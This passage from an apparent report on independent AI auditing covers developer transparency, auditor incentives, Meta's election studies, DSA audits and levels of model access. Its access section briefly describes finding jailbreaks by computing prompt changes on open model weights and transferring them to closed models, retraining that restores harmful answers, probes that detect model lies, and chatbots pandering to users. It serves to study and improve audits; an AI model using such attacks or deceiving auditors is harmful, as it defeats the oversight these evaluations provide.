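Giving both sides a zero for topics they left out makes the comparison fairer. Outside work on Google's models then averages 2.11, compared with 1.30 for Google's own release reports. For Anthropic the figures are 1.66 and 0.51. This method still favours outsiders a little, because one study of one Anthropic model is enough to fill in a topic for the whole company. Outsiders give more detail than developers about well-known models, but the order can reverse for less popular ones. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, scored 0.86 for its own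 report, while outsiders scored 0.43 because they had published only one study of its model. People choosing an obscure model may have only the developer's claims to rely on.

The comparison also leaves out dangers such as biological weapons. METR and the UK AI Security Institute test for these dangers in cooperation with developers, work that Reuel and colleagues excluded as outside their subject.

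### Less about bias and energy

Developers' release reports have become less detailed. Combining the quarterly averages gives these yearly figures:

| Year of release | Reports | Bias | Energy and emissions | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025 (January to September) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

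Reuel and colleagues also followed individual companies and found that reporting declined at Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta, for example, gave detailed bias results for its early Llama models but only vague mentions for the latest one in the study. Part of the overall fall could still come from new developers that never reported much.

Reporting partly recovered in the third quarter of 2025, when the average for all topics rose from 0.28 to 0.66 and the average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09. Energy reporting did not recover. Only 11 models came out that quarter, so a few conscientious developers could account for the rise.

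Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about the reasons. One company employee said bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. The same employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. A university researcher instead attributed the gap on bias to a lack of good tests, because bias depends so heavily on context. Sensitive content gets more attention partly because an offensive answer can embarrass the company.

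Only five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies, and the researchers found them through their own contacts. Under the interview guide, interviewers also had to show people the charts before asking why the trends were happening, which invites an explanation even from people who don't know one. Still, the remarks about bias and the environment are admissions that go against the speakers' own interests, and they fit the figures. Developers knew how to report energy use in 2022, so a lack of methods cannot explain why they stopped.

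### What only the developer knows

Outsiders cannot make up for every omission by developers. They cannot measure the electricity used to train a model, for example, although they can test a released model for stereotypes as often as they can afford to. Their work on financial cost averaged just 1 for the models of Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Developers can lack information too. An employee told the interviewers that some computing providers will not reveal a data centre's postcode, which a developer would need to calculate the emissions from the centre's electricity.

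Labour has the worst coverage. Only 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned the people who label data or moderate content, and Reuel and colleagues found no outside evaluations on the subject. Outsiders do know something about these jobs from newspaper investigations and from testimony like that collected from moderators by Foxglove, which the search would have missed. But a few workers' accounts cannot show how many people a company employed on a particular model, or what it paid them.

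### What each side chooses to study

Companies publish research papers as well as release reports. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An OpenAI model used the titles and abstracts to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from companies. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received credit in proportion to its share of the authors.

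The companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, while work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Across all generative AI research, the companies produced fewer than half as many papers as the universities but received about 50% more citations.

Strauss and colleagues then searched for words linked to high-risk uses and problems, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "hallucinations". They found these in about 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones. The counts below are adjusted for authorship:

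| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations | 28 | 24 |
| Influence on behaviour, such as flattery | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in everyday use, but by their figures universities do only slightly better. They estimate that 15% to 35% of papers on testing deal substantively with products already in use, with little difference between companies and universities. Companies devote a larger share of their papers to accuracy than universities do, presumably because customers complain about wrong answers.

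The study also left out unpublished research and system cards, the release reports in which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic describe tests of their products, so it doesn't measure how much testing the companies do, or even how much they publish. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, and Strauss and colleagues argue that they have little reason to publish what those records show about harm. University researchers seldom get these records, which may be why they also write so little about products in use.

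### A score for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main AI model, using 100 yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. Two researchers answered each question independently and agreed 89% of the time.

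The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14.

All but one of the companies published results showing what their models can do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only three published evidence that their safeguards work. Ten disclosed nothing about the energy and water used, or the carbon emitted, in building their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and such overlap can raise a model's score because the answers were in its training data.

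The average in 2024 was 58, but the drop since then exaggerates the decline in transparency. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept only nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies that scored badly; without those, the 2025 average would have been 49. Changes in what individual companies disclose are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs published its energy use and emissions in 2024 and stopped in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

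### How companies responded

Companies could contest their scores before publication, and many did. The average score rose by almost ten points at this stage, nearly a quarter of the final average, mostly because companies corrected or added information. An outsider working only from public documents would therefore have rated the companies as considerably more secretive.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30% of companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six companies that had not submitted one, including Anthropic. Those six scored an average of 25, compared with 54 for the seven that prepared their own. Some of that difference may reflect the effort a company puts into its report.

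Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among seven companies that declined and were not scored. Wan and colleagues give some of the reasons without naming the companies that gave them. One said it was not an AI developer, another said its staff were too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. The third objection is weak, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, and business customers often want to know what they are buying.

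Competition and lawsuits are better reasons for secrecy. A company facing copyright claims takes a risk by listing its training data, and one that has spent billions on computing power may not want rivals to know how it used that power. IBM got every point for disclosing what went into its model, so full disclosure is possible. But IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, and it probably had less to lose than a leading developer.

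### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' conduct as well as their openness. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathers evidence, including companies' survey answers, and a panel of outside experts grades the companies from A to F in several areas.

None of the nine companies graded in the AI Safety Index in July 2026 scored above a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. The best grade for information sharing was a B+, but no company scored above a D+ for "existential safety", which concerns AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

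These grades depend more on judgement than the transparency scores do. Anyone can check whether IBM disclosed its energy use, but experts can reasonably disagree about what counts as a good plan for controlling AI smarter than people. The institute also has strong views, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". A low grade for existential safety therefore partly reflects the institute's view on whether anyone should be building such systems yet, and it does not measure how today's chatbots affect their users.

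Readers can check one of the panel's criticisms against the companies' own documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. The Transparency Index might not register such a change, because it gives a company a point for publishing the level of risk it considers unacceptable, and the company keeps the point if it later publishes a higher level.

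## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator can be independent of a company in some ways but not others. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, chose their own question and method for *Gender Shades*, but Gebru's new employer, Microsoft, could have punished her for the result.

It therefore helps to ask six separate things about an evaluation:

- who chose the system to examine
- who set the question
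- who paid
- who controlled the equipment, meaning the computers, the data and access to the system
- who decided what the report said and who could read it
- who could punish the author

Birhane and colleagues' minimum condition for an auditor, separation from the engineering team, settles none of these.

### Taking part without having authority

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the computers and data that evaluators use. It calls an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies those resources. The evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and continue their work after the current project ends.

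The PAAI framework covers Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence. Power has two parts. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority means controlling computing power, data, funding and model access. Access covers the terms of use, such as how long free computing credits last. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous and suits the setting where people will use the system. Independence is whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish and continue their work without anyone's approval.

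Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa, using public documents from late 2022 to 2025:

| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the equipment | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, wholly or partly | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two |
| African team | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
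| African team | Shared | 1 | Partial |
| African team | African team | 2 | High |
| African team | None needed, because the team only reviewed documents | 2 | Only over the review itself |

Uhura was one of the three projects in the second row. For it, Masakhane, a community of African researchers, translated two English tests into six African languages and gave them to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team published its own conclusions, but it could see only the models' answers and would have had to stop if the companies had withdrawn access.

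The African participants had less say in a Spanish study of software that reads fetal ultrasound scans. Researchers in Barcelona designed and ran the evaluation, while hospitals in five African countries supplied scans and ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting them. The work needed only one ordinary graphics card, so the cost of hardware does not explain why the hospitals did not help design or run the evaluation.

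In these projects, teams that designed an evaluation had at most partial independence unless they also controlled the equipment. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because they define independence to include the ability to run tests. Their coding also affects the result. They say they treat a supplier's free credits as partial control, but they coded Uhura and two other projects that relied on credits as having no control.

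A high rating also does not mean that an evaluator is independent of the developer. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation and one of the two highest scorers, tested speech-recognition models that it had trained itself. The other top-scoring project adapted existing models to judge the mood of tweets. Neither faced the usual difficulty for an outside auditor, which is needing a company's permission to test its closed product.

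Adan and colleagues then examined three joint tests by an international network of ten government AI institutes, most of them from rich countries. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In the second test, in February 2025, Kenya's institute marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. By July it was writing its own tasks, ten in total, on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and set the scoring rules. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, and they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff had no control over the scorers, though they were among the people best able to spot the errors in Kiswahili.

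There is no record of Canada running a model in any of the tests either, so national poverty does not explain how the work was divided. The two countries may have agreed to specialise, but the published reports do not show whether they did. Either way, an evaluator can depend on other evaluators as well as on the company.

### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

Many people distrust commissioned audits because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Even without bribery, lenient auditors end up with the work if companies keep the auditors who pass them and drop the ones who don't. Raji and colleagues cite research on car emissions tests in which owners were much less likely to go back to a testing station that had failed their vehicle.

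The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator. Factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The trial covered 473 factories around two large cities. About half continued as before, and the rest had a new system for two years:

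1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Factories under the old system paid 24,000 on average.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

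Near the end, the same engineers took readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. They found that 29% of the old-style audits had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a very clean result. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 80%.

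The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found them more truthful under the new one, so the possibility that firms that were already more honest volunteered for the new system does not explain the result.

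The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories got all four together. The old price was often too low to cover the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from paying enough for the work, regardless of who paid. Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on each other. Repeat visits alone, for example, would do little while factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment a requirement in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

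### From factories to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. The incentive to please a client surely exists in AI too, and Raji and colleagues list signs of it in other fields. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them. However, the hope of selling other services did not affect the quality of expert reports written for takeover targets.

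The remedy used in Gujarat is harder to apply to AI audits than the diagnosis. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second visit can expose a false reading. An AI auditor can be lenient without reporting any false numbers, by examining a product that is likely to pass, choosing a generous measure of fairness or leaving out a group that the system treats badly. Repeating the same test would give the same favourable result, so it would not expose the leniency.

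Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and most of the factories made textiles. Many firms could calculate a hiring tool's pass rates, but few can judge whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon. The factories reduced their pollution because a regulator could fine them or cut off their electricity. A truthful report on an AI product may change nothing if nobody with such powers reads it.

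### Reputation, rules and expertise

Whether reputation keeps an auditor strict depends on who hires it. Defenders of commissioned audits argue that an auditor who approves bad products will lose its reputation, but Gujarat's factories hired their own auditors, so a reputation for leniency was an asset. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a famous name to protect, yet it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Enron was also paying the firm for consulting. Reputation might work better for AI if the hospitals and employers that buy a product could read the audit and compare it with their own experience. HireVue made this harder by requiring readers of its audit to accept a legal agreement.

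Professional standards are another possible safeguard, and they can help when someone enforces them. Gujarat required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports. These rules failed because hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. After Enron's collapse, the United States set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not.

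A more serious objection is that the people who understand AI systems best tend to work in the industry or close to it. An auditor who stays with one client for years learns how its systems fit together, which may be necessary for finding subtle problems. Research on food inspections found that frequent contact with a business could make inspectors more expert, but it also made them easier to pressure or bribe.

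*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks for a compromise by comparing nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It recommends that government bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could check companies' management and security and run black-box tests. The US or the EU might need hundreds of government staff under this arrangement. The paper describes how other industries divide the work but does not measure which arrangements catch the most faults. Its description of company-selected auditors as "lenient for re-selection" comes from earlier research and is not new evidence of leniency.

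The Gujarat trial partly addresses the point about expertise. Audit firms that worked under both systems had the same skills under each, but they reported more truthfully when the factories could neither choose nor pay them. A regulator could likewise recruit auditors from the AI industry and decide where to send them and what to pay them. It would be harder to stop those auditors from hoping for a later job at the companies they audit.

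### Pymetrics, HireVue and "audit washing"

Critics of the two hiring companies' audits accuse the companies of "audit washing", or using an audit to look accountable without becoming accountable. Both companies chose to be audited and picked and paid their auditors, but they differed in what else they controlled.

The university researchers who examined Pymetrics called their work a "cooperative audit", and Raji and colleagues object that the company helped to frame the questions. The findings may therefore be accurate but cover only what Pymetrics was willing to have examined. The company had less influence later, because the contract prevented it from withholding payment over a bad result or suppressing that result. Including its employees as co-authors is harder to defend.

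HireVue had less control over the questions because ORCAA consulted outside groups, but HireVue chose which product to audit and controlled who could read the report. The audit led to a real repair, so it was not just for show. The charge of audit washing better fits HireVue's press release, which presented the audited case as more typical than ORCAA had.

A company can also promote a narrow accuracy claim without hiring an auditor. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if the claim is true, it does not address the lawsuits over how Clearview obtained people's photographs.

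### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta took more care over independence than either hiring company. It let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US presidential election, which no outsider could have done alone. Meta covered the cost of the research, but the academics took no money from the company. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. It could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

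Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism, was the official observer of the Meta 2020 US election research partnership and watched more than 500 hours of its meetings. He concluded that the research was trustworthy but should not be a model for others, because it was "independence by permission". He explained his reasoning in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

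Some academics wanted to design and test new features that might reduce political hostility. Meta refused, so the academics could only vary what already existed, for example by asking people to leave Facebook for a while or by showing them posts in chronological order. They also never held the raw data. They checked the code and could watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it.

Depending on Meta's staff for data had another drawback. One team asked for network data, showing who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After the journal Science had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have had network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

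Meta also influenced which results came out first. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. The first headlines suggested that Facebook had not done much harm to politics. The researchers may have had an innocent reason for their recommendation, because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. A later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), was also reassuring, finding no detectable effect from removing political adverts for six weeks.

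The academics had no control over how Meta described their work. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to evidence that Meta's platforms "alone" do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner said this went further than the papers did, and that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause. Several of the academics disagreed with Meta's account too, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but it waited after the academics objected.

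Their right to publish still mattered a great deal, judging by another project from the same year. Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of not using Facebook for a week. People who stopped using it reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). School districts suing Meta allege that it shut the research down and did not publish the findings. Meta has said it stopped the research because the method was flawed. Outside academics with a contractual right to publish could have let readers judge the method.

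### The feed that changed during the experiment

One of the election experiments later showed why control of the equipment matters. From late September to late December 2020, the researchers gave some Facebook users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the normal algorithmic feed. Content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% less common in the normal feed, which seemed to show that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

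Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had altered the normal feed around the election. It made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. The original paper did not report these changes. Using a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

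If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall, lasted throughout the experiment and did not affect the time-ordered feed, then without them untrustworthy content would have been roughly 22% less common in the normal feed than in the time-ordered one, rather than 41%. The true distortion is smaller because the experiment had already been running for 40 days on election day. However, a surge of false stories after the vote could have hidden some of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. The algorithm may well have helped, but probably by less than the reported 41%.

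Science published the criticism with an editorial saying the measures may have affected the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The original researchers had acknowledged that a different algorithm might have given different results.

Meta had an obvious reason to act against false claims of fraud, and nothing suggests that it changed the feed to influence the study. But Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm, whereas the academics had registered their plans in advance to prove they weren't adjusting them to suit the results. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company which knows it is being studied could improve its product during the study. The academics' final say over the text did not protect them against such changes.

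### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections.

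The law removes several of the powers that HireVue had. A platform cannot decide whether to be audited, and it must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. It must also publish the report, though it may remove confidential passages from the public version. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor also cannot sell the platform related services from a year before the audit to a year after it, which deals with the conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had.

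The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. Gujarat limited an auditor to three consecutive years with a factory, while Article 37 allows ten. European regulators can investigate platforms themselves, and public reports let outsiders check the audits for weak work, so the auditors may report more honestly than Gujarat's did. Regulators could also repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests, although Duflo and colleagues' reasoning suggests these checks would achieve less while platforms choose their auditors.

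Leniency is most likely where the law is vague. A platform has either published a required document or it hasn't, but auditors can reasonably differ about whether it has assessed its effect on elections "diligently". *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) points out that the Act requires platforms to assess their algorithms without saying how. It warns that traditional auditing firms could reduce ambitious ideas for examining algorithms to a standard routine, or fail to carry them out because of subcontracting and tight deadlines. This warning is based partly on what the firms advertised and told regulators, so it is a forecast about the audits.

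### Who pays academics and campaigners

Outside auditors also need money and data. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (2026) compares social media with the drug, tobacco and food industries, where researchers have documented bias in favour of the industries that support academic work. Academics in those fields can often produce their own data, but social media platforms hold data that nobody else has, so academics who refuse a platform's money may still need its goodwill to get data. Bagchi and colleagues took no money from Meta and did not let it review their paper, but they relied on data it had supplied. By 2024, Meta had not updated that data for two years.

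Academics who test AI models often depend on free credits. Adan and colleagues found that none of the access schemes used by the African projects offered long-term support that renewed automatically. Researchers had to reapply, and OpenAI granted renewals at its own discretion. Having to reapply gives researchers a reason to avoid offending the company, even if it never threatens them. Uhura's results may be sound, but readers should know that OpenAI provided credits and employed some of the co-authors, just as they should know that Pymetrics paid its auditors.

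Charitable foundations usually have no product to protect, so their grants leave evaluators freer to criticise. Adan and colleagues count such a grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder cannot take it back at will during the funded period. But foundations decide which subjects to fund and which grants to renew, and some have ties to the industry. Google's charitable arm, for example, is one of the backers of the Lacuna Fund, which supported one of the African projects. The fund requires its grantees to publish their data and results, which makes an unwelcome finding harder to suppress.

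Campaign groups choose their own targets and questions, and companies seldom have much influence over them. But the groups' incentives can be the opposite of a paid auditor's. A group that raises money by warning about a technology has more reason to publish an alarming result than a reassuring one. This can affect what it chooses to test, even if its numbers are right. Innovating for the Public Good tested chatbots' answers to attacks on Democratic candidates but not on Republicans.

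Opponents can correct for such a bias if they can see the evidence. ProPublica published the data behind its COMPAS investigation, so Northpointe could argue from the same figures and a later researcher could correct them. Innovating for the Public Good omits the sample size from its published account of its chatbot test, so nobody can check the error rates from that account in the same way.

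## Access to models, data and legal permission

The academics who studied Facebook during the 2020 election had the final say over their papers but never held the raw data. An evaluator can be free to publish and still see too little to work out what happened. How much evaluators see depends on the technical access a company gives them and on whether the company and the law allow them to investigate.

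### Four kinds of access

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation to produce a probability for each word that could come next. Training sets the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that govern these calculations. *Activations* are the values that a particular text produces inside the layers.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

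| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the evaluator chooses | Test sets, paired tests, hand-written jailbreaks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Attacks that use the probabilities to get closer to a forbidden answer |
| White-box | All the weights and activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Automated attacks, study of the model's workings, retraining to uncover hidden abilities |
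| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, usage details, the company's own test results | Tracing a fault to its cause, checking whether a repair addressed it |

An evaluator can have one kind of access without the others. The testers who asked chatbots questions about voting had only the answers, whereas the reporters who investigated Rotterdam's welfare model had the model, its code and its training data.

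Outcome records, which show what later happened to the people a system scored, are also useful to evaluators. They might show, for example, whether a defendant was arrested again. The deployer usually holds these records, so an evaluator may be able to get them without the developer's agreement.

### How a hospital's records exposed a biased algorithm

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product with the help of a large academic hospital that ran it.

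The hospital's records covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. They included the insurance claims used by the algorithm, the risk scores it produced, and each patient's later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. The researchers also knew what the algorithm was designed to predict.

On average, Black patients were at the 52nd percentile of risk and white patients at the 50th, so the scores alone would not have revealed the algorithm's racial bias. A paired test, like those researchers run on résumés, would also have failed, because the algorithm did not use race and changing a patient's race would not have changed the score.

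Adding the cost records would have made the algorithm look fair, because it predicted the following year's cost of care about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The algorithm would have passed a test of whether a score means the same thing for each group, like Northpointe's in the COMPAS dispute.

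The health records showed that, at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The disparity arose because the system predicted cost. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because Black patients had worse access to care or less trust in it. An accurate prediction of spending therefore underestimated how ill they were. The researchers calculated that selecting equally sick patients of both races would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

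They tested this explanation by training new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when a model predicted chronic illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Together, they tried predicting a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone. This produced an 84% reduction in the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients with the same score.

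The detailed findings come from one hospital, and they rely partly on diagnoses. Black patients there made fewer outpatient visits, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses, in which case the true gap was wider. But the researchers identified the fault and its cause without the manufacturer's permission or the algorithm's internal formula. Singh's team at Michigan could similarly test Epic's sepsis alerts by comparing the scores with what happened to patients.

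### The case against relying on outputs

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides evidence about the actual system, works with any kind of model, and carries less risk for the company than deeper access. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

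Their main argument is that no auditor can try every input. A model might misbehave only when it sees a rare phrase, which a test set is unlikely to contain. An auditor with the model's weights can use software to calculate which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, and so search for failures much more efficiently. Auditors without the weights can sometimes get this benefit by developing attacks on an open model and trying them on the closed one. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, this way.

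Outputs also do not show which part of a product produced them. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. Microsoft's testers could tell which with MAI-Image because they could turn the filters off.

Retraining a model can reveal abilities that don't appear in its normal outputs. Developers train models not to give harmful answers, but the underlying knowledge often remains, and further training on a few harmful examples can make the model give those answers. This matters if someone might steal the weights, or if the developer publishes them or lets customers retrain the model.

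Casper and colleagues also give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot tells users what they want to hear about politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for signs of pandering. Showing that the model's activations did not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones would be stronger evidence that the chatbot was not pandering.

When Google lobbied the EU over its AI law in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. This is a fair point about source code, because a trained model's behaviour depends mostly on weights that are not in the code, but it is not an argument against access to the weights or the training data.

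Casper and colleagues show that deeper access allows more kinds of tests, but did not measure how much it improves auditors' results. They acknowledge that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect. Three of the researchers worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from deeper access.

### An experiment with three resources

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used simulations to measure how much access helps an audit. A small neural network, called a probe, took the place of the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe had access to, the number of queries, and the probe's size, which stood in for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

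The probe first received only the model's answer, then the probabilities or raw score behind it, and then the model's layers, starting with the one nearest the output. The results for the second and third tasks below are AUCs, the measure Singh's team used for sepsis alerts. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries |
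|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
| Spot answers that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Raises the AUC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries, if the probe can see more than the answer |
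| Spot lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | One layer adds 0.13 to the AUC; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without any layers and 0.06 with them |

The first task is a basic fairness audit, which measures the gap between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor can calculate this gap from the outputs, so they mainly need enough of them. Larger probes also reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10.

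In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's answer to a different input. For example, an auditor might ask about a rejected applicant, and the lender might send back the model's decision on a similar applicant who was accepted. The swapped answer looks plausible, so probes given only the answer did no better than guessing, however many queries were used. The layer nearest the input helped more here than in the other tasks, probably because it retained signs of which input the model had processed.

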